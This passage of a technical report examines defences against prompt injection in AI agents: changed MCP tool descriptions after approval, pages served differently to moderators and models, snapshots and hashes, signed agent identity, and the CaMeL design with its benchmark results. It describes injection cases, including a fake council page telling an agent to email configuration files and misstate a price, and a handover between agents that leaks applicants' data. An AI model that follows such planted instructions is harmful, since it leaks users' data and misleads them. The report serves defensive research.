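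The NSA wrote in May 2026 that a trusted MCP server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without fresh approval, and that users often don't learn of the change. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats, stated more broadly in March that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. Cursor's fix is a partial exception because it covers changes to the configuration entry. Check Point doesn't report whether Cursor also asks for approval again when a server rewrites a tool's description but the launch command stays the same.

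The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Security Best Practices* uses the term TOCTOU for DNS lookups. Rashidi notes that researchers have mostly studied TOCTOU flaws and MCP threats separately, although both are forms of the same problem.

### How often tools change

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 51.1% had changed the description, software packages or network addresses they advertised. Kraishan classes 40.6% as having changed silently, meaning that a description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Most of these cases involved rewritten descriptions, many of which may only improve the wording.

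A more worrying group of 370 servers had moved to a different host but kept the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were surely routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry from April 30 to July 28, 2026. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions had changed. Over 89 days, about 19% of entries had changed, although this figure rests on fewer independent observations. Kraishan's much higher 51.1% leaves out servers with a single version. Counting every server in the registry, it becomes

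4,547 / 21,643 ≈ 21%,

which is close to Bharti's 89-day figure, although the periods differ.

Neither study measured changes in the tool descriptions that models read. The registry holds only a summary of each server, up to 100 characters long, and doesn't record tool definitions.

Kraishan also searched source code from 14,353 servers for overt malicious instructions in tool descriptions and found none, which is good evidence that the obvious form of the attack was rare in public code. The search could have missed disguised instructions, and it didn't cover live servers, which may send descriptions that differ from those in the published code.

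A tool's behavior can change even when its description doesn't. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test requests to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the researchers had fixed the software versions. The sample is small, and a changed response isn't necessarily harmful. But if the descriptions stayed the same, a hash of them would have missed all seven changes.

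### Asking again after a change

The marketplace in the earlier example could store a hash of a photo with the moderator's verdict, and an MCP client can do the same for a tool. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a copy of what it displayed and a hash of that copy. Before the model uses the tool again, the client computes the hash of the current version. The old approval still applies unless the hashes differ, in which case the client blocks the tool, shows the user what changed and asks for approval again.

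The client should then give the model the same copy that it compared, without loading the list again.

The hash has to cover whatever the user's decision depended on. The table compares what three kinds of check would detect.

| Change after approval | Hash of the launch command | Hash of the tool's definition | Repeated test requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New launch command | Yes | Only if the definition also changes | Only if responses also change |
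| New description | No | Yes | Only if responses also change |
| New behavior under the same command and description | No | No | If a test request reveals it |

*ProbeID* proposes the last kind of check. A trusted party records a tool's responses to many test requests at approval. The client later repeats a secret random selection of them and compares the results. If a change affects 5% of the possible requests, the chance that 32 independently chosen requests all miss it is

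0.95^32 ≈ 19%.

With 64 requests, it falls to about 4%. But a tool that returns the right answer while secretly copying the user's data elsewhere would pass the check every time. In a trial with an agent, the check reduced the number of tasks affected by changed tools from 15 to 9 out of 16.

A new prompt also has to show enough for the user to make a real decision. If it shows only the tool's name, as a simplified confirmation box might, the user is likely to approve the familiar name again. Kraishan recommends that the registry provide a comparison between versions and that clients require consent when the host changes.

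### The cost in attention

How many prompts would this create? Bharti found that about 1.47% of registry entries changed on a typical day. For a user with ten average servers, a prompt after every change would mean

10 × 30 × 0.0147 ≈ 4.4

prompts a month. At Bharti's recent rate for descriptions alone, it would be fewer than one. These are rough estimates because live tool definitions may change more or less often than registry entries. The average also hides large differences, since 5% of the servers produced 61% of the changes.

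Almost all of the four prompts a month would concern harmless changes, though that number seems tolerable. In an example from trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a routine update rewords three tool descriptions, and each change triggers the same alert as an attack. A user who has approved fifty harmless updates may not read the next one. OpenAI made the same point about link warnings, but neither source measures how quickly people stop reading.

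Some servers also have good reasons to change their tool list during a session. In *MCP*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user describes servers that add tools after someone logs in or after detecting what kind of project is open. Asking the user to approve only the new tools would be less disruptive than asking them to approve the whole list again.

Clients can avoid some needless prompts by ignoring differences that can't affect the tool. When Bharti compared hashes of raw text with hashes that another program had computed after removing extra spaces, 34 of 781 descriptions wrongly appeared to have changed. Cursor's rule that even one space triggers a prompt is stricter, but it applies to commands that run on the user's computer, where a space can change what a command does.

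An organization can also have one person review each change for everyone. If 1,000 employees used the same ten servers, individual prompts would require about 4,400 decisions a month, while a central reviewer would make about four. MCP Hangar planned to have an administrator approve each new digest. A central reviewer would have more time to read each change, but one mistake would affect all 1,000 employees.

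Limiting what a tool can do reduces the harm a careless approval can cause. The NSA recommends running tools in isolation and denying them access to files and networks they don't need. A weather tool without file access can't read a login key itself, even if its code changes. But in Invariant Labs' email test, the malicious description worked through a different tool that already had the necessary access. Isolating the weather tool wouldn't prevent that, so the client would still need to ask for approval again when the description changed.

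## Which designs close the gap

Asking for approval again after each change works for a tool whose definition changes a few times a year, but it would not work for a busy news site that changes every few minutes. Most designs for web content therefore try to give the model the same copy the moderator judged. Others limit what a bad page can do if one gets through.

### One fetch for both readers

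The most reliable design extends the remedy for the bicycle photo to whole pages:

1. One fetcher opens the link and stores everything the server returns.
2. A program converts the stored page into the text and images that the model would receive.
3. The moderator judges that text and those images.
4. If they pass, the software places the same text and images in the model's input.
5. The software doesn't let the model open the link again.

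The last step is easy to overlook. An agent that also has an ordinary browsing tool may open the link for more detail and read a live copy that nobody has checked.

The moderator and the model are then certain to get the same content, even if the moderator takes a week. In exchange, the model reads an older version of the page and has to wait for the verdict, and the developer has to run a fetcher that attackers can't use to reach internal machines.

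The guarantee doesn't cover users, who get a fresh copy when they click the link. If a site has a special version for agents, as TIME does, the fetcher may store that version. The moderator can then at least judge the sponsored text in it, but the design doesn't reveal that people receive a different page.

A developer who relies on a vendor's fetching tool may be unable to put a moderator between the fetch and the model. Anthropic's tool returns the page's text and retrieval time in the same response as Claude's answer, so the developer can store and check the text only after Claude has read it.

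### What a snapshot has to contain

Saving the server's first reply is often not enough, because a link may return only a redirect. The fetcher has to follow the redirect, test the new address and store the final page. If it stored only the redirect, the destination site could still change the page.

Scripts cause a similar problem. Some sites send a nearly empty page and use scripts to fill it in, and Anthropic's tool doesn't support such pages. To capture their content, a fetcher has to run the scripts in a browser, save the resulting page and then remove the scripts, which could otherwise request new content whenever someone opens the snapshot. The snapshot may also miss an advertisement or a paragraph that loads a second after the save.

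The snapshot needs its own copies of frames and style files, as well as pictures. Style files determine which text is visible, so if one stays on the original server, the site's owner can hide or reveal a paragraph after the moderator has approved the page.

Even a complete snapshot doesn't help if the moderator and the model read it differently. Chen and colleagues note that a page's text changes after its scripts run, whatever name the visitor declares. Besides the kinds of hidden text on Saxton's page, they list page metadata and invisible Unicode characters. A moderator could miss those characters even when reading the page as plain text, while the model would still receive them. The software should therefore remove them or make them visible before the moderator or the model reads the page.

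Length limits can also cause the moderator and the model to read different amounts of the same document. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper in PDF form takes about 125,000 tokens. If a developer sets the fetch tool's limit at 100,000, the model loses roughly the last fifth of the paper. A moderator that stops at 50,000 tokens would check only half of what the model reads. A safer design shortens the document first and gives both the same shortened text.

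### Search tools that serve stored pages

Several vendors already serve stored pages to models. AWS's *Web Search* describes a tool for OpenAI models on Amazon's Bedrock platform. The tool searches an index that Amazon maintains and takes full pages from a cache inside AWS. If the cache has no copy, the model tells the user or continues with the information it has. Administrators can grant permission to use the live web, but for now every page still comes from the cache. AWS writes that a future release may fetch live pages for those who have granted permission.

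OpenAI's search tool for developers uses the live web by default, but a setting restricts it to cached or indexed content. An older preview version ignores that setting, so a developer still using it could request stored pages and get live ones.

ChatGPT has a similar mode for organizations with strict data rules. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that pages may be missing, incomplete or out of date, particularly if they depend on scripts or a login. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh any particular page, and the results may not include when a page was cached. The company advises against using the mode to prove what a page contained at a given moment. Similarly, a moderator can't establish which copy its verdict covers without a timestamp or a hash.

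Neither AWS nor OpenAI promises in its documentation for these tools that a moderator has approved the stored copy. OpenAI warns that cached pages may contain malicious instructions. A cache helps only if the moderator also reads from it. If the moderator visits the live page instead, the gap between the two copies may be larger than with two live requests.

Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a non-malicious example. Claude gave Slack's limits as 101 rows and 10,000 characters, while Slack's live documentation listed 201 rows and 20,000 characters, most likely because the cache held an old page.

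Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let developers bypass the cache. Doing so should fix an outdated answer about Slack, but it would defeat the purpose of a moderated snapshot, which works only if the model reads only the stored copy.

### Binding a verdict to exact content

Sometimes the model has to download the content again, for instance because different companies run the moderator and the model, and storing every page would cost too much. A cryptographic hash can then connect the verdict to the content, just as it can connect a user's approval to a tool's definition. If the model's copy has the same hash as the copy the moderator judged, the verdict applies. Otherwise, the moderator judges the model's copy.

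Comparing only the content that arrived catches both changes over time and differences between fetchers. Sending mismatches for review is better than rejecting them outright, because outright rejection would have discarded many harmless images from the Conceptual Captions dataset.

Whoever computes the second hash must have the copy that the model will read. If the marketplace sends a link and the model's provider downloads the photo, the marketplace can't hash the provider's copy. It could download the photo a third time and get a matching hash, but that wouldn't prove that the model received the same photo.

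The hash also has to cover everything the verdict depends on. A hash of a page's code doesn't change when the site replaces a linked picture, so a snapshot of the page needs a list of all its files with a hash for each, and a hash of the list. Alternatively, the software can hash the text and images that go into the model's input. This also detects differences in how the page is read, and it ignores changes that never reach the model, such as a new color scheme.

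A verdict can become outdated even if the content stays the same, because the moderator's rules may change or someone may find a mistake. Storing the version of the rules with the hash helps the software identify which pages need another review.

### Prices and account pages

A snapshot is unsuitable when the user needs current information, such as the price of a plane ticket, whether a payment has reached a bank account, or a login code that expires after a minute. In these cases, an approved copy from an hour ago may be worse than no copy.

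A moderator that fetches pages separately would need the user's login to open account pages, and few people should hand that over. The agent's browser can instead pass the moderator the copy it has already received. The website then can't show the moderator a different page, but the moderator receives private data, such as the user's bank balance. Running the moderator on the user's own device would avoid sending that data to another company.

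If the agent will act on the page, the software has to check the page again just before acting, as in the validation step before a click. The page can still change in the short time between the check and the action unless the seller's server combines the two. Even then, a separate moderator can receive a different page.

A shop's page often contains both stable and live content, and software can treat them separately. The model could read the product description from an approved snapshot, while a program fetches the live price and accepts only a number. The number can still be wrong, but it can't contain a new instruction to the model.

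### Comparing copies fetched under several identities

Testing whether agents and people receive the same page requires requesting it as both, as PARALLAX does, and allowing for how much the page changes by itself. Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search engines also fetch pages as a browser and flag text that appears only in the agent's copy, a check that would have flagged TIME's advertisements.

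The full method needs 18 requests per page, spaced two seconds apart, which is too slow for a user waiting for an answer. An AI company could instead run it as a weekly audit and use faster checks in between.

Fetching flagged pages again some days later removes many false alarms. When Chen and colleagues did this after four or five days, 90% of the alterations under AI names were still there, while only 5 of the 41 pages that the control visit by Chrome had flagged by chance differed again. Counting only repeated differences would thus have removed 36 of the 41 false alarms, but also lost about a tenth of the apparent alterations. It would also miss a page that was altered for a single day.

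The checker's browser identity also has to be convincing. Among sites that served an ordinary Chrome browser, 10.4% refused a simpler program that only claimed to be Chrome. A checker should therefore use a full browser to fetch its comparison copy. It then has to fetch the agent's copy the same way, because running scripts for only one copy would itself create differences in the text.

Besides the blind spots of the PARALLAX survey, such as photographs and cloaking by network address, the comparison has a more basic limit. When the copies differ, someone still has to judge which one is genuine.

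### Signed identity for agents

Many sites refuse a visitor that claims to be an AI agent because they can't verify the claim. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, would let any agent prove its identity. The protocol is still a draft. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the September version, which works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address.
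2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address of the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key, usually keeps it for later visits, and uses it to verify the signature.

Unlike a User-Agent, this identity can't be copied, because a valid signature requires the private key. It also works from any network, so a small developer doesn't have to buy a block of IP addresses.

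A valid signature proves that the sender of the original request held a key published at that address. It doesn't prove who runs the agent or that the agent is harmless. Someone who intercepts a request may also be able to reuse its signature. A minimal signature covers the site's name but no particular page, so it works for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and suggest that agents sign more of the request. The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from the published list, but each site will accept it until it updates its copy of the list.

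The argument for signing is based on the refusals that Chen and colleagues measured. At present, mainly companies that publish their own network addresses can get a verified identity, while open-source agents and researchers must either accept refusals or pretend to be a browser. Signing would also let website owners limit or charge one agent without blocking all of them.

The argument against signing requests is that a site can use the signature to identify which agent to deceive. Meunier and Major acknowledge that signing reduces anonymity, and they list "Providing different content to bots" among the protocol's uses. A site could use this to send Markdown to agents that prefer it, but a hostile site could send an injection only in response to requests signed by one company's agent. An outside moderator couldn't reproduce those requests without the private key.

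This objection applies mainly to smaller agents, because signing lets a site cloak reliably where it could previously only guess which visitors were agents. A site can already recognize the large companies' agents by their network addresses, so signing adds little risk for them. The case for signing looks stronger at the moment, because the refusals are common and well measured, while cloaking against agents was rare on popular sites.

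The risk also depends on how the moderator fetches the page. If the moderator and the model share one signed fetch, a site can't single out the agent without also sending the same page to its moderator. An occasional unsigned browser visit can then test whether people receive that page too. The worst arrangement would be a separate moderation crawler that signs under its own name, because sites could then identify every check with certainty.

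Signing an agent's request also guarantees nothing about the page the site returns or what the same address will return tomorrow.

### An exact match and a wrong verdict

Giving the model the same copy that the moderator checked does not help if the moderator approved a bad page. BrowseSafe-Guard caught 94% of injections on Markdown pages. At that rate, a detector would approve six out of 100 pages with injections. A snapshot would deliver those six to the model unchanged, and a hash check would confirm that each matched the approved copy.

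A shared snapshot can spread an injection that moderation missed. If the site removes the injection after an hour, a live fetch the next day is safe, but the stored copy still contains it and may go to thousands of users. A system that reuses verdicts needs a way to withdraw them. It can use hashes to find every stored copy of the page, including copies saved under other addresses, and every answer that relied on one.

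### Keeping the planner away from the page

Some designs limit the harm from a page that the moderator wrongly approved. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two language models. One plans the work without reading untrusted text, and the other reads that text but can't use tools.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how CaMeL does this:

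1. The planner reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores whatever the tools return. The planner never reads these results.
3. When the program needs something from a page, such as a date, the quarantined model reads the page and returns the value.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before a tool runs, it applies the developer's rules, for example that private data may go only to people with permission to read it.

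Suppose a user asks an agent to look up the price of garden-waste collection on Saxton's fake council page and email it to a housemate. The planner writes a program that fetches the page, extracts the price and sends one email. The page's planted instruction to email configuration files to a stranger can't add a second email, because the planner finished the program before the page arrived. This holds even if the page changes after the check or the site sends agents a different copy.

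The instruction to call the £52 subscription free could still succeed, because CaMeL limits which steps the program can take but can let a false value pass through them. The quarantined model reads the instruction and may return the wrong price, which the program would then send to the housemate.

### How well CaMeL works

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel software. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in its original evaluation, with comparable performance on tasks.

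*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the two injections that were counted as successful in that first evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document, a case CaMeL's designers don't claim to protect against. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text search wrongly flagged the quotation as a successful attack.

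Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but show a greater loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (June 2026) reported a run in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59. Its developers had an interest in the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, so a well-tuned version of CaMeL may complete more than 29.

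*The LLMbda Calculus*, which also compares CaMeL with other designs, found that CaMeL's results depended on the developer's rules. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. In two further trials, the user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could run any tool named in the file, which gave control back to whoever had written the file.

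Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched the rules off. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models, but far fewer attacks succeeded. This is probably because they chose different attacks, since a fixed program is better at preventing new steps than at preventing false values.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
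|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Newer models may still need CaMeL, despite GPT-5.5's result without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed, as rewritten injections did against GPT-5.5 in the BrowseSafe++ test. CaMeL limits the agent's steps whether or not the model recognizes a particular wording.

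On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may shrink as models improve. Part of the difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's results before the tool has returned any. To make this workable, the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format.

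The few successful attacks against CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent requested a summary of a database of job applicants and included it in its instructions to a messaging agent. The database contained an injection. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole message as trusted and added an email sending the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but untrusted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to the other.

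Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, with an interpreter that keeps tool results out of the instructions. No attack succeeded against this version. Task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

### Plans for a screen the planner can't see

CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that click on a screen, because they normally look at the screen before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a program with a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo.

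The test of this design used 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. The protected agent completed 28% of them on its first attempt and 57% when success on any of five attempts counted. The higher figure applies only if someone can pick out the successful attempt, which is difficult outside a benchmark.

A deceptive page can also influence which of the program's branches the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The program already included a step for closing such notices, so the protection against new steps didn't stop the agent from clicking the advertisement and going to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped one version of the attack but missed another, in which the advertisement's code also imitated a cookie notice.

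### Restricting what the agent can do

A simpler way to limit damage is to remove risky abilities. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. The setting restricts ChatGPT's browsing to cached pages, turns off agent mode and deep research, and limits other connections that could leak data. OpenAI writes that an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer, and that the setting doesn't guarantee that data won't leak.

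Anthropic's restriction on its fetching tool is narrower. Claude can open an address that came from the user or from earlier results, but not one it composed itself. This limits leaks of private data through web addresses.

Restrictions limit the user even when no page is deceptive, because deep research is always off. For an assistant that only answers questions, they also do little to prevent the most likely harm, a false answer. They are most worthwhile for agents that can spend money, send messages or read private files. These agents still benefit from a moderated snapshot, because the moderator blocks some bad pages before the restrictions have to contain them.

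### The designs compared

The table compares the designs by their effect on differences between the moderator's copy and the model's, except where it mentions people.

| Design | Change over time | Difference between fetchers | Difference in reading | Main cost or remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fetch, same stored bytes for both | Removed | Removed | Remains | Page may be out of date |
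| One fetch, same extracted text and images for both | Removed | Removed | Removed, apart from later filtering or resizing | Page may be out of date; live and private pages fit badly |
| Stored pages for the model only | Remains and may grow | Remains | Remains | Moderator may check a different copy |
| Hash stored with the verdict | Detected | Detected | Detected only if the hash covers the model's actual input | Harmless changes need another review |
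| Recheck just before use | Reduced, or removed if check and use are one step | Remains if the moderator fetches separately | Remains | Needless stops; a short window usually remains |
| Copies fetched under several identities | Estimated, so that it can be discounted | Often detected, including between agents and people | Remains | Extra requests; misses cloaking by verified address |
| Signed agent identity | Remains | Fewer refusals, but easier cloaking | Remains | Outside moderators can't copy the identity |
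| Planner separated from the page (CaMeL) | Remains, but can't add steps | Remains, but can't add steps | Remains, but can't add steps | Fewer completed tasks; false values get through |
| Restricted actions | Remains, with less possible harm | Remains, with less possible harm | Remains, with less possible harm | Lost features; false answers get through |
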